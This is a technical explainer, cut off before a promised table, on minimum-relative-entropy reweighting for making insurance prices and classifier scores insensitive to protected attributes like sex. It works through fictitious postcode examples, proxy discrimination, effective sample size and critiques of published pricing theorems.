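# Minimum-relative-entropy reweighting to make a classifier or reward model insensitive to a protected attribute, and what proxy variables do to it

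## Scores, protected attributes and the nearest reweighted distribution

Minimum-relative-entropy reweighting is a statistical method for changing an average in a population while disturbing the population as little as possible. It gives each case a weight. Among all the sets of weights that bring the average to the required value, it selects the set whose weighted distribution is closest to the original. Survey statisticians and causal inference researchers have used methods of this family for years. *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing* (Miao and Pesenti, 2026) applies the method to discrimination by looking for the nearest distribution under which an insurance price no longer responds to a characteristic such as sex. The same mathematics works for other scores, such as a classifier's estimate of the chance that a borrower repays, or the mark that a reward model (a model trained on human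 comparisons to score a language model's answers) gives to an answer.

The difficulty in all these settings is that other data, such as a person's address or occupation, also contain information about their sex or ethnicity.

### Aware models and blind scores

A protected attribute, D, is a characteristic that a score is not supposed to depend on. Law and social convention determine which characteristics are protected. *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) notes that European law bars insurers from using sex in pricing, and that ethnicity usually has a similar standing. The permitted features, X, are the inputs that a score may use. Some of them are proxies, meaning that they carry information about D. The same paper gives the example of smoking status, which correlates with sex but also has a well-established effect on health, so a life insurer can hardly ignore it.

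Let Y be the outcome to predict. A model fitted with the protected attribute among its inputs is an aware model, and in the ideal case it equals the expected outcome given everything known:

h(x,d) = E[Y | X=x, D=d]

The obvious way to protect D is to leave it out. The best prediction from permitted features alone is then the blind score, E[Y | X=x], which the insurance literature calls the unawareness price. The two are connected by an identity from elementary probability:

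E[Y | X=x] = Σ_d h(x,d) · P(D=d | X=x)

So the blind score is a weighted average of the aware model's scores over the groups, with weights that depend on x. A model that predicts Y well without receiving D as an input will still approximate the right-hand side, whether or not anyone intends it to.

A small fictitious portfolio illustrates this. It has two groups of equal size, coded D = −1 and D = +1. The only permitted feature is a postcode flag X, also −1 or +1. In group +1, 80% of people live in postcode +1, compared with 20% in group −1. Y records whether a person makes a claim within a year, and the aware model's probability of a claim is h(x,d) = 0.5 + 0.1x + 0.1d.

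| Postcode X | Group D | Share of population | Aware model | Blind score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

In postcode +1, 80% of residents belong to group +1, so the blind score there is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66. In postcode −1 the proportions are reversed and the score is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.34. A member of group −1 in postcode +1 has a claim probability of 0.50 but receives a score of 0.66, because most of their neighbours belong to group +1.

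### Direct use, proxy inference and the group gap

People who call a score unfair to a group may have quite different things in mind, and the example allows a number for each.

A score uses D directly if D is one of its inputs. Two people in the same postcode who differ in D then get different scores, here 0.20 apart. The blind score does not use D directly.

Proxy inference is the part of a blind score that comes from guessing the protected attribute from permitted features. The average of D in postcode x is 0.6x, so the blind score is 0.5 + 0.1x + 0.06x. The term 0.1x is the effect of the postcode itself, which the aware model also contains, and the term 0.06x is proxy inference. *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) gives two necessary conditions for proxy inference: X and D must be statistically dependent, and the aware model must vary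 with d.

The group gap is the difference between the groups' average scores in the unweighted population. Under the aware model, group +1 averages 0.66 and group −1 averages 0.34, a gap of 0.32. Under the blind score, which leaves out D, the averages are 0.596 and 0.404, so the gap narrows to 0.192. Proxy inference contributes 0.072 of that. The other 0.12 would persist under the score 0.5 + 0.1x, which includes no inference about group membership, because more members of group +1 live in the postcode with more claims.

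*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which average prices differ with D without any proxy inference. Two independent permitted features, X₁ and X₂, have correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 with D, and all three variables are standard normal. The expected claim equals X₁ regardless of D. X₂ predicts D well, but knowing D doesn't improve the prediction of claims once X₁ is known, so the aware and blind prices are the same. The average price among people with D = d is still 0.1d. An insurer obliged to make prices independent of D could charge 0.9X₁ − 0.1X₂, which has zero correlation with D and so is independent of it in this model, but this would mean pricing people partly on X₂, which has no bearing on their expected claims. The paper therefore overstates the case when it concludes that such an insurer could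 charge only one flat price. It also concludes that a competitor with a different mix of customers could go on using X₁.

More proxy inference can also narrow the gap between groups. Suppose the postcode effect in the fictitious portfolio had the opposite sign, with h = 0.5 − 0.1x + 0.1d. The blind score would be 0.5 − 0.04x, and the groups would differ by 0.048, compared with 0.12 without the proxy term. Proxy inference would then hide most of the disparity, a possibility that Lindholm and colleagues also raise. They prove more generally that avoiding proxy discrimination does not guarantee any of the standard group-fairness criteria, and that proxy discrimination can remain even when prices have the same distribution in every group.

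The amount of proxy inference varies widely in real portfolios. Abootalebi and colleagues found weak but systematic gender-related effects in two sets of insurance claims. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, used ethnicity as the protected attribute and found a substantial effect for one ethnic group.

### Measuring how far a reweighted population has moved

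Reweighting leaves every individual record as it is and changes how much each one counts. If case i has probability p_i in the original distribution P and q_i in the new distribution Q, its weight is w_i = q_i/p_i. The weights average 1 under P. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy, summarises them in one number:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ_i q_i log(q_i/p_i)

KL(Q‖P) is the average under Q of the logarithm of the weight. It is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. It is only loosely a distance, because KL(Q‖P) and KL(P‖Q) generally differ.

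If Q gives any probability to a case that P rules out, KL(Q‖P) is infinite, so the nearest distribution never includes such a case. Miao and Pesenti chose the divergence for this reason. Sex, nationality and age band are categories, and a method that could change their values could give a policyholder a value for sex, such as 0.3, that matches no category.

### Deriving the tilt

Let Φ be a quantity with value Φ_i for case i, and suppose we want its average to be zero after reweighting. In the pricing theorem, Φ measures how strongly a price responds to the protected attribute, but the derivation is the same for any Φ. We minimise KL(Q‖P) subject to E_Q[Φ] = 0 and to the probabilities in Q summing to 1.

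The standard tool is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which adds each constraint to the objective with an unknown coefficient:

L = Σ_i q_i log(q_i/p_i) + η Σ_i q_i Φ_i + λ (Σ_i q_i − 1)

At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each q_i is zero:

log(q_i/p_i) + 1 + ηΦ_i + λ = 0

Solving for q_i gives p_i exp(−ηΦ_i) times a constant that is the same for all cases. The requirement that probabilities sum to 1 fixes the constant, so that

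w_i = q_i/p_i = exp(−ηΦ_i) / Z, where Z = Σ_j p_j exp(−ηΦ_j)

Weights of this form are called a tilt. When η is positive, the tilt shifts weight from cases with a high Φ to cases with a low Φ. An exponential is never negative, so the solution needs no separate constraint to keep the probabilities nonnegative.

The remaining step is to find η. As η rises, the average of Φ under the tilted distribution falls at a rate equal to the variance of Φ under that distribution. Unless Φ is the same for every case, this variance is always positive, so the average is zero for at most one value of η. Newton's method can find that value in a few steps.

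In a dataset of n records, each record starts with probability 1/n and the sums run over records. *GENMETA-Lite* (2026), a paper on combining medical studies that measured different variables, sets out the same Lagrangian for weights on individual cases. This procedure is entropy balancing, which Jens Hainmueller introduced for causal inference. It reweights untreated people until the averages of their characteristics match those of treated people. *Entropy balancing is doubly robust* (Zhao and Percival, 2015) shows that the resulting weights are again exponential tilts. Entropy balancing has several constraints, each with its own multiplier.

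In the fictitious portfolio, D is +1 for 80% of the residents of postcode +1 and −1 for the other 20%. With Φ = D, the constraint is that the two groups have equal shares. The unscaled weights are exp(−η) for group +1 and exp(η) for group −1, so the shares are equal when 0.8 exp(−η) = 0.2 exp(η), which gives η = log 2. The unscaled weights are therefore 1/2 and 2. Their average is Z = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, and dividing by Z gives final weights of 0.625 and 2.5. The KL divergence is 0.223. Using 0.1D instead of D would multiply η by ten and leave the weights unchanged.

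The constraint has to be conditioned on postcode. Across the whole portfolio, the groups are equal in size and D already averages zero, so the same constraint without conditioning would change nothing.

### Why there is only one answer

At most one distribution can meet the constraint at the minimum KL divergence from P. If two did, an equal mixture of them would also give Φ an average of zero, because averages are linear in the probabilities. KL divergence is strictly convex in Q, so the mixture would be closer to P than either of them, contradicting the assumption that they were the closest. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) states this uniqueness result for any convex set of distributions.

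Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, reaches the same conclusion without calculus, by a route that also confirms the tilt as a true minimum. Write Q* for the tilt that meets the constraint. The logarithm of its weights is −ηΦ − log Z, and for any Q with E_Q[Φ] = 0 the average of that expression is just −log Z. It follows that

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q*) + KL(Q*‖P)

Any other candidate Q is farther from P than the tilt is, by exactly the divergence of Q from the tilt. The tilt therefore has the smallest possible divergence from P, −log Z, which for the postcode is −log 0.8, or 0.223 as before.

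### Cases that the data lack

Reweighting can only change how much existing cases count. If every resident of a postcode belonged to group +1, D would equal +1 throughout, and no weighting could bring its average to zero. In general, zero must lie strictly between the smallest and largest values of Φ in the data. Dymetman proves that a suitable tilt exists under this condition when the number of possible cases is finite, and the same holds for several constraints, each with its own multiplier, if the target lies inside the region that the data span. *FIDE* (2026), a paper on experimental design, covers targets outside that region, where no weighting can satisfy the constraints, and targets on its edge, where the nearest distribution must give some cases a weight of exactly zero, which no finite η can do.

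Coding the two groups as 0 and 1 would be enough to reach the edge, because Φ = D would then never be negative, and its average could be zero only if the reweighting discarded group 1 altogether. Causal inference has a similar condition, the overlap assumption, which Zhao and Percival state as 0 < P(T=1 | X) < 1. At every value of the features X, there must be some chance that a person is treated (T = 1) and some chance that they are not.

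### Effective sample size

Well short of infeasibility, reweighting can rest on very few people. The usual gauge is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision as the weighted data:

n_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

The effective sample size n_eff equals n when all weights are equal. Cases with weights near zero are nearly discarded, as *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) points out, and this lowers n_eff. A few very large weights also lower it, because the other cases then count for little. Multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves n_eff unchanged. In a large sample, the ratio n_eff/n converges to (E[w])²/E[w²]. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (Lee, 2026) derives this limit for survey weights.

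Among 1,000 residents of postcode +1, the 800 in group +1 each have weight 0.625 and the 200 in group −1 each have weight 2.5. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 640. When reweighting gives two groups equal shares, the effective sample size is 4p(1−p) times the actual one, where p is the original share of either group. With a 99-to-1 split, 1,000 people would give an effective sample size of about 40, and the ten people in the smaller group would carry half the total weight.

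KL divergence and effective sample size both penalise uneven weights, but they are not interchangeable. *MDRefine* (2024), a software package for reweighting molecular simulations, relates them through averages of the weights, with an arithmetic average for effective sample size and a geometric one for KL divergence. In the postcode example, exp(−KL) is 0.80 while the effective fraction is 0.64. The effective fraction can never exceed exp(−KL), because an arithmetic average is never below the geometric one. A large divergence therefore always means lost precision, but the effective sample size still needs checking when the divergence is modest.

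The formula goes back to the survey statistician Leslie Kish and assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, according to the description of the survey-weighting package *balance* (2023). This assumption is a particular weakness in fairness work, because weights built to neutralise a protected attribute depend on that attribute, and so does the aware model. The figure of 640 is therefore a rule of thumb for the precision of a reweighted average, and the actual loss may be larger or smaller.

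## The insurance-pricing result behind the method

A tilt can bring the average of any quantity Φ to zero. Miao and Pesenti choose a Φ whose average equals the rate at which an insurance price changes with a protected attribute. Their result covers the expected claim and prices that include a margin for large losses.

### Prices with a margin for large losses

Insurers usually charge more than the expected claim, because they need a margin for bad years. A distortion risk measure builds in that margin by making large losses count for more:

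ρ(Y|x) = E[Y γ(U) | X=x]

U is the rank of a loss among policyholders with the same permitted features, running from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. The weight function γ sets how much a loss at each rank counts. If γ equals 1 at every rank, the price is the expected claim, which is the blind score. In the paper's numerical examples, γ equals 1 for the lower nine tenths of ranks and 3 for the top tenth. The price is then the expected claim plus 0.2 times the Expected Shortfall, which is the average of the largest tenth of losses.

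All these prices depend on x alone, but D can still influence them through the losses.

### Sensitivity as a derivative

To measure that influence, Miao and Pesenti multiply D by 1+ε, hold everything else fixed and see how fast the price changes as ε moves away from zero:

∂_D ρ(Y|x) = lim_{ε→0} [ρ(h(X, D(1+ε)) | x) − ρ(h(X, D) | x)] / ε

The limit has a simple form, which Huang and Pesenti (2025), in *Marginal Fairness*, also use:

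∂_D ρ(Y|x) = E[D · ∂_d h(x,D) · γ(U) | X=x]

Scaling D by 1+ε changes the aware model's output for a person by about εD·∂_d h. Averaging this change over the people at a given rank gives the shift in the loss at that rank. The price is a sum of losses weighted by γ(U) at each rank, so the change in price is the sum of these shifts with the same weights. The quantity inside the expectation is the Φ of the pricing theorem.

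In the fictitious portfolio, ∂_d h is 0.1 and D averages 0.6 in postcode +1, so the expected-claim price there has a sensitivity of 0.06. The proxy inference in this postcode is also 0.06, but only because D averages zero across the portfolio. If group +1 made up 80% of both postcodes, D would be independent of postcode and there would be no proxy inference, but the sensitivity would still be 0.06 in both. Huang and Pesenti make the same point with a linear model, in which the sensitivity is D's coefficient times the average of D given x, whether or not D and X are related.

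The sensitivity can also be zero when losses do depend on D. Huang and Pesenti construct a case in which D determines only the smaller losses and a separate variable determines the larger ones. A price based on the Expected Shortfall of a sufficiently small upper tail excludes the losses that D affects, so its sensitivity to D is zero. The expected claim in the same population is sensitive to D, so whether a price has zero sensitivity depends on the pricing rule as well as the data.

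For sex and other categories, Miao and Pesenti apply the formula to a slightly smoothed version of the category codes, and the choice of codes affects the result. They also keep X fixed while D changes, and leave indirect discrimination for future research.

### The nearest insensitive distribution

For each x, Miao and Pesenti look for the distribution Q that minimises KL(Q‖P) under two kinds of constraint. The sensitivity to every protected attribute must be zero, and the expected loss must stay where it was:

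E_Q[Y | X=x] = E_P[Y | X=x]

This mean constraint is meant to prevent cross-subsidy, in which customers with one set of permitted features pay for the claims of customers with another.

Their Theorem 1 gives the weights of the solution. Write Φ₁, …, Φ_m for the sensitivity terms of m protected attributes, η₁, …, η_m for their multipliers and θ for the multiplier of the mean constraint. Then

w = exp(−η₁Φ₁ − … − η_mΦ_m − θY) / C(U)

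C(U) = E_P[exp(−η₁Φ₁ − … − η_mΦ_m − θY) | X=x, U]

The numerator is the familiar tilt. The denominator, C(U), varies with the rank of the loss, whereas an ordinary tilt divides by a single constant Z. Unlike an ordinary average, a γ-weighted average depends on ranks, which reweighting can change. If large losses become more common, a loss that used to be at the 90th percentile may now be at the 80th, and γ should then weight it differently. The proof keeps the original ranks and requires them to remain uniformly distributed under Q, which dividing by C(U) enforces. When γ is 1 everywhere, ranks don't matter and the paper replaces C(U) with a single constant for each x.

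Uniqueness follows from strict convexity, as for any tilt. Existence is harder. Theorem 2 collects the terms Φ₁, …, Φ_m and the deviation Y − E_P[Y|x] in a vector W and works with the function

K(t) = log E_P[exp(t·W) | X=x, U=u]

The gradient of K at t = −η, where η is now the vector of all the multipliers, is the average of W at rank u under the tilted weights. Setting the integral of this gradient over all ranks to zero therefore imposes every constraint at once. If a solution exists, it is unique and supplies the multipliers, provided that some integrability conditions hold and W is non-degenerate, meaning that no component of W is constant or a linear combination of the others. The theorem does not guarantee a solution, so in practice an insurer has to try solving the equations to find out whether one exists.

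### Several attributes at once

Each additional attribute adds a constraint, and constraints that are feasible one at a time may not be feasible together. Suppose everyone in a postcode has one of three combinations of two attributes: (+1, +1), (+1, −1) or (−1, +1). For the first attribute to average zero, half the weight must fall on (−1, +1), and for the second to average zero, the other half must fall on (+1, −1). That leaves no weight for people with (+1, +1), but no finite tilt can reduce their weight to zero.

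Miao and Pesenti propose a compromise for such cases. They first find a separate distribution Q_i for each attribute, under which the price is insensitive to that attribute alone, and they omit the mean constraint at this stage. They then choose importance weights π_i that add up to 1 and look for the distribution that minimises

π₁ KL(Q‖Q₁) + … + π_m KL(Q‖Q_m)

subject to the mean constraint. The result is a barycentre, a kind of central point among the Q_i. Without the mean constraint, its weights would be a geometric average of the separate weights, w₁^π₁ · … · w_m^π_m, rescaled to average 1. The proof shows that the sum of divergences above equals KL(Q‖Q_b) plus a constant, where Q_b is the geometric-average distribution, so the sum is smallest when Q equals Q_b. The mean constraint multiplies these weights by exp(−λY), with λ chosen to restore the expected loss.

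Taking a geometric average of the tilts weakens each one. For an expected-claim price, w_i is proportional to exp(−η_iΦ_i), so w_i^π_i is proportional to exp(−π_iη_iΦ_i). Each attribute therefore gets only a fraction π_i of the tilt needed to remove the price's sensitivity to it, and about 1−π_i of that sensitivity should remain.

### The simulated motor portfolio

Miao and Pesenti test both solutions on an artificial motor insurance portfolio. The protected attributes are sex (D₁, with women coded −1 and men +1) and marital status (D₂, coded −1, 0 and +1). Men make up 40% of policyholders. The permitted features are hours driven (X₁, coded −1, 0 and +1) and vehicle value in thousands (X₂). Half of the men but only a quarter of the women drive many hours, and the distribution of vehicle values differs with marital status. The losses follow

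Y = 15 + 3X₁ + X₂/4 + 5D₁ + 3D₂ + noise

where the noise has a standard normal distribution. The price is the expected loss plus 0.2 times the Expected Shortfall at the 90% level. They simulate 500,000 cases, solve numerically for the multipliers and average the results over 50 runs that met their convergence criteria.

The table gives the absolute sensitivity, averaged over the permitted features. The totals are subject to rounding.

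| Distribution | Sex | Marital status | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.69 | 1.39 | 3.07 |
| Insensitive to sex, no mean constraint | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Insensitive to marital status, no mean constraint | 1.72 | 0 | 1.72 |
| Insensitive to sex, with mean constraint | 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Insensitive to marital status, with mean constraint | 1.89 | 0 | 1.89 |
| Insensitive to both, with mean constraint | 0 | 0 | 0 |
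| Barycentre with equal importance weights | 0.89 | 0.76 | 1.64 |

The full solution removes all the sensitivity, by definition, and lies furthest from the original distribution in KL divergence. Part of that ordering is guaranteed, because a distribution that meets every constraint cannot be closer to the original than the closest one that has to meet only some of them.

Protecting one attribute under the mean constraint made the price more sensitive to the other. Sensitivity to marital status rose from 1.39 to 1.65 when the price became insensitive to sex, and sensitivity to sex rose from 1.69 to 1.89 when the price became insensitive to marital status. Without the mean constraint, sensitivity to the other attribute hardly changed. An insurer that protected only the attribute named in a regulation could therefore increase the influence of one that the regulation omits.

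The barycentre leaves slightly more than half of each sensitivity, close to what the dilution argument predicts. The prediction also holds for unequal importance weights. With π = 0.2 for sex, 81% of the original sensitivity to sex remains, and with π = 0.8, 22% remains. By the same reasoning, roughly 80% of the sensitivity to each of five equally weighted attributes would remain. The barycentre is therefore a weak remedy when many attributes need protection at once, which is the situation it is meant for.

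For an insurer with no view on the importance weights, Miao and Pesenti suggest choosing them so that both sensitivities fall by the same proportion. They report weights of 0.58 for sex and 0.42 for marital status as the optimum. Their results don't support this, because at those weights the sensitivities are 0.76 and 0.86, reductions of 55% and 38%. Equal weights give much closer reductions of 47% and 45%.

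### What the mean constraint does to the price

When the price is the expected claim, the mean constraint alone ensures that reweighting doesn't change it. The price under Q is E_Q[Y|x], which the constraint sets equal to the blind price, E_P[Y|x]. The customer therefore still pays the part of the price that comes from proxy inference.

In postcode +1 of the fictitious portfolio, Q has to give the two groups equal shares while keeping the overall claim rate at 0.66. The weights that achieve this are:

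| Group D | Claim | Original share | Weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Yes | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.377 |
| +1 | No | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.123 |
| −1 | Yes | 0.10 | 2.83 | 0.283 |
| −1 | No | 0.10 | 2.17 | 0.217 |

The groups now have equal shares and the price is still 0.66. To keep the average at that level, the reweighting raises the claim rate from 0.70 to 0.753 in group +1 and from 0.50 to 0.567 in group −1. Both groups therefore claim more often in the reweighted population than they do in reality.

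Miao and Pesenti allow the mean constraint to be dropped by setting θ to zero. The weights for an expected-claim price then depend only on x and D, and they do not change the claim rates of 0.70 and 0.50. The price becomes 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.60 in postcode +1 and 0.40 in postcode −1. These prices contain no proxy inference, but they produce the cross-subsidy that the constraint was meant to prevent. Residents of postcode +1 pay 0.06 less than their average claims, and residents of postcode −1 pay 0.06 more.

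In this portfolio, 0.60 and 0.40 are also the discrimination-free prices. A discrimination-free price averages the aware model's predictions over the groups, using weights that do not depend on x. Abootalebi and colleagues call the groups' shares of the whole portfolio a natural choice of weights. The agreement depends on the two groups being the same size. In one of Miao and Pesenti's examples, the expected loss is x/2 + D/4 and 60% of policyholders are men (D = +1). The discrimination-free expected loss is then x/2 + 0.05, while zero sensitivity without the mean constraint gives x/2.

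### The linear case

The conflict between the constraints is easiest to see in a linear model, h(x,d) = β₀ + β₁x + βd, when the weights can depend only on D. Zero sensitivity requires βE_Q[D|x] = 0, which makes the expected claim β₀ + β₁x. The mean constraint requires the expected claim to be β₀ + β₁x + βE_P[D|x]. In postcode +1, for example, the price would have to be both 0.60 and 0.66. Both constraints can hold only if βE_P[D|x] = 0, in which case the price was already insensitive.

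Miao and Pesenti report that the linear case has no solution for an expected-claim price, because only an infinite multiplier would satisfy their equations. But the loss Y in their model includes a random error, and their weights depend on Y, so reweighting can change the error's distribution. If the error is normal with variance σ², the factor exp(−θY) shifts its mean by −θσ². Setting θ = −βE_P[D|x]/σ² restores the expected claim, and the multiplier on Φ can then be chosen to make the average of D zero, provided that D takes both positive and negative values. A solution therefore exists, and their result holds only if the error must keep its original distribution.

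The extra solution does not help a customer, though, because it removes βE_P[D|x] from the part of the price that comes from D and adds the same amount back as a higher average error. The claim rates in the postcode table show the same effect for a yes-or-no outcome.

### Prices with a margin should not move either

A price with a margin for large losses depends on the whole distribution of losses, so fixing the mean would not normally be enough to fix the price. But the denominator C(U) in Theorem 1 has a consequence that Miao and Pesenti do not draw. It makes the weights average exactly 1 at every rank:

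E_P[w | X=x, U] = 1

For any function f of the rank, it follows that

E_Q[f(U) | x] = E_P[f(U) w | x] = E_P[f(U) · E_P[w | x, U] | x] = E_P[f(U) | x]

Once x is known, the rank of a loss determines its size, so Y is itself a function of U. Choosing f(U) = Yγ(U) gives

ρ^Q(Y|x) = ρ^P(Y|x)

Reweighting therefore leaves the distribution of losses given x unchanged for any γ, so the price doesn't change either. The weights change only how often each value of D occurs among people with losses of a given size.

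The problem comes from how the proof handles ranks. The original optimisation allows Q to change the distribution of losses, as long as the insurer recomputes the ranks afterwards. The proof instead requires the original ranks to stay uniform, a stricter condition that rules out every distribution under which the price could have changed.

By the same argument, the mean constraint is redundant. Y is constant at a given rank, so the factor exp(−θY) in the numerator cancels with the same factor in C(U), and any value of θ satisfies the equations. One component of W is also constant at each rank, so the non-degeneracy condition of Theorem 2 fails unless the insurer drops the mean constraint. The insurer loses nothing by dropping it here, because the expected loss stays the same without it.

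The paper's numerical results seem inconsistent with Theorem 1. In one example, the insensitive price rises above the best-estimate price for men at high values of x. For a given x, men's losses in this example are women's losses shifted upwards, so the original price lies between the best-estimate prices for women and men. The plotted price therefore cannot be the one Theorem 1 implies. In the motor portfolio, the plots show different prices under different reweightings, although all the solutions with C(U) in the denominator should give the original price. The sensitivities also differ with and without the mean constraint (1.65 and 1.40 for marital status), although a redundant constraint should make no difference.

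Part of this may come from an inconsistency in the proof, which imposes the mean constraint on the aware model's prediction h(x,D) but writes Y in the final formula. A constraint on h(x,D) would not cancel, because people with equal losses can have different predictions. That could explain why the sensitivities differ and why the linear case appeared to have no solution, but it cannot explain the prices, because the weights would still average 1 at every rank. Numerical approximation is another possibility. In a simulated sample almost every loss has its own rank, so a program has to pool neighbouring ranks to estimate C(U), and wide pools would let the distribution of losses shift.

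The formula printed for the benchmark in the same comparison, the discrimination-free price, also contains an error. It weights the groups by P(D=d | X=x) instead of by fixed shares. With those weights, the expected-loss part of the price equals the blind score, so it still includes proxy inference.

In June 2026 the economics index IDEAS listed the March 2026 revision of Miao and Pesenti's paper as the latest, so no later version settles these questions.

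The barycentre is an exception to the algebra. Its final rescaling uses a single constant for each x, so it can change both the distribution of losses and a price that includes a margin. The mean constraint still keeps the expected claim fixed.

### Changing the pricing rule instead

An insurer can also leave the distribution unchanged and change the rule that turns losses into prices. Huang and Pesenti do this and call a price marginally fair if its sensitivity to the protected attribute is zero. They separate predicting losses, where the insurer may use D, from setting prices, which uses only x. This separation fits the European Union's insurance rules, which they describe as allowing insurers to use sex to model claim costs but not to let it influence premiums.

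Their method replaces γ with the nearest weight function ℓ that makes the sensitivity zero, where nearest means the smallest integrated squared difference. Let φ(u) be the average of D·∂_d h among people with features x and rank u. The sensitivity under ℓ is the integral of ℓ(u)φ(u), so the problem has one linear constraint and its solution is a projection:

ℓ(u) = γ(u) − kφ(u), where k = ∫γφ du / ∫φ² du

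Unlike the weights in Theorem 1, this adjustment changes the price, and the change can be large because the optimisation does not require ℓ to average 1. Huang and Pesenti leave random error out of their derivation, so in postcode +1 the ranked quantity is the aware model's prediction, which is 0.50 for the bottom fifth of ranks and 0.70 for the rest. In these two ranges, φ is −0.1 and 0.1. Starting from γ = 1, the formula gives k = 6 and weights of 1.6 and 0.4. The price is then 0.2 × 1.6 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.384, which is below the expected claims of either group.

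Dividing ℓ by its average of 0.64 keeps the sensitivity at zero and raises the price to 0.60. This is the price that reweighting gave without the mean constraint. In this small example, then, both methods remove the same amount from the price once the weights average 1. (Huang and Pesenti use a different perturbation for categorical attributes, so the calculation illustrates the projection and is not their recommended treatment of sex.)

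Abootalebi and colleagues list these two papers among the few that define fairness through derivatives of a model. Both papers' basic definition of sensitivity holds X fixed when D changes. For example, the calculation perturbs nationality but not postcode, even if the two are closely related.

Huang and Pesenti also define a cascade sensitivity, in which a change in D also changes the features related to it. In a linear model, the total response to D is its own coefficient plus, for each permitted feature, that feature's coefficient times its average change per unit of D. In the fictitious portfolio, the average of X is 0.6d in group d, so the response rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.16. The groups are two units apart, so the total difference is 2 × 0.16 = 0.32, which equals the group gap under the aware model.

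Cascade sensitivity therefore counts the effect of living in a postcode with more claims as part of the effect of D, even though the postcode would matter equally for members of either group. Similarly, if smoking is more common among men, a life insurance price with zero cascade sensitivity to sex has to offset some of the real difference in risk between smokers and non-smokers. Huang and Pesenti base the calculation on statistical dependence and make no causal assumptions, so it treats a feature the same way whether D influences it or is only correlated with it.

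## Reweighting a classifier's scores at prediction time

A classifier's score for a yes-or-no outcome is an expected value, like an expected-claim price. If Y is 1 when a borrower defaults and 0 otherwise, E[Y | X=x] is the probability of default. The weight function γ is then 1 at every rank, and the simplest version of the pricing theorem applies. Miao and Pesenti tested the theorem only on simulated portfolios whose loss formulas they wrote themselves. With a learned classifier, the formulas have to come from data. The steps for reweighting a classifier's scores follow from the theorem, but nobody seems to have published a test of them.

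### From two fitted models to one score

The training data must record D, but the classifier doesn't need to know D when it scores a new case.

1. Fit the aware model h(x,d), with D among its inputs.
2. Fit a second model for P(d|x), the share of each group among people with permitted features x.
3. For the x of the new case, compute Φ(x,d) = d · ∂_d h(x,d) for each group, and find the η that solves Σ_d P(d|x) Φ(x,d) exp(−ηΦ(x,d)) = 0.
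4. Compute the tilted shares q(d|x) = P(d|x) exp(−ηΦ(x,d)) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes them add up to 1, and return the score s(x) = Σ_d q(d|x) h(x,d).

The procedure leaves out the mean constraint, which would hold the score at its blind value.

In postcode +1 of the fictitious portfolio, Φ is 0.1d and η is about 6.93. The weights are again 0.625 and 2.5, with a KL divergence of 0.223 and an effective sample size of 64%. Each group's tilted share is one half, so the score is 0.60, compared with a blind score of 0.66. In postcode −1, η is −6.93, the two weights swap, and the score is 0.40, compared with a blind score of 0.34.

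With only two groups, the constraint can be solved by hand. If Φ is positive for one group and negative for the other, then

q(+1|x) = |Φ(x,−1)| / (|Φ(x,−1)| + |Φ(x,+1)|)

The score no longer depends on P(d|x). Only one pair of shares satisfies the constraint, so replacing KL divergence with any other measure of distance would give the same score. The model for P(d|x) still determines how large the weights are, so an error in it would matter to someone who applied the weights to real records.

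The effective sample size of 64% indicates that the reweighted score is less precise than the blind score. Half of the reweighted score in postcode +1 comes from the claim rate of group −1, but only a fifth of the residents provide evidence about that rate. With 1,000 residents and a separately estimated claim rate for each group, the standard error is about 0.019, compared with 0.015 for the blind score.

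Fitting an aware model can also reintroduce proxy inference. Many training methods shrink coefficients towards zero to avoid overfitting. Suppose this halves the coefficient of D in the example, from 0.1 to 0.05, but leaves the postcode coefficient free to adjust. The best-fitting postcode coefficient rises from 0.1 to 0.13, because the postcode absorbs part of D's effect. With equal shares, the score in postcode +1 is now 0.63, so half of the proxy inference remains even though the fitted model's sensitivity is exactly zero.

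The procedure has to act on the probability, before a threshold turns it into a decision. Most small changes in d don't change a yes-or-no decision, so its derivative with respect to d is zero almost everywhere and there is nothing to correct.

### The discrimination-free price

The scores of 0.60 and 0.40 equal the discrimination-free prices for half-and-half shares. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, define such a price as

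h*(x) = Σ_d h(x,d) · P*(d)

The blind score is the same sum with P(d|x) in place of P*(d). The reference shares P*(d) are the same for every x, so a person's postcode does not affect how the groups are weighted in their score. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) defines the price by two components, the regression function and the distribution P*.

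Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, had already proposed a way to remove proxy effects without banning contentious variables such as zip codes and credit scores. Lindholm and colleagues describe this method as essentially the same as their own, but they add a probabilistic justification and address the bias it can cause in the total. They also note that when P* equals the actual group shares, the formula is the one used to compute partial dependence plots, a common tool for displaying what a machine-learning model has learned.

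The paper illustrates this with a small health insurance portfolio in which gender is the protected attribute. Women make more claims than men among both smokers and non-smokers, and 85% of smokers are women, compared with 30% of non-smokers. The blind claim rate for smokers therefore contains a good deal of information about gender. The table shows how different shares change the predicted claim rates and the predicted total. The actual total is 112 claims. The paper reports the blind score and the shares of 44.8% and 48.3%; the other rows follow from the same counts.

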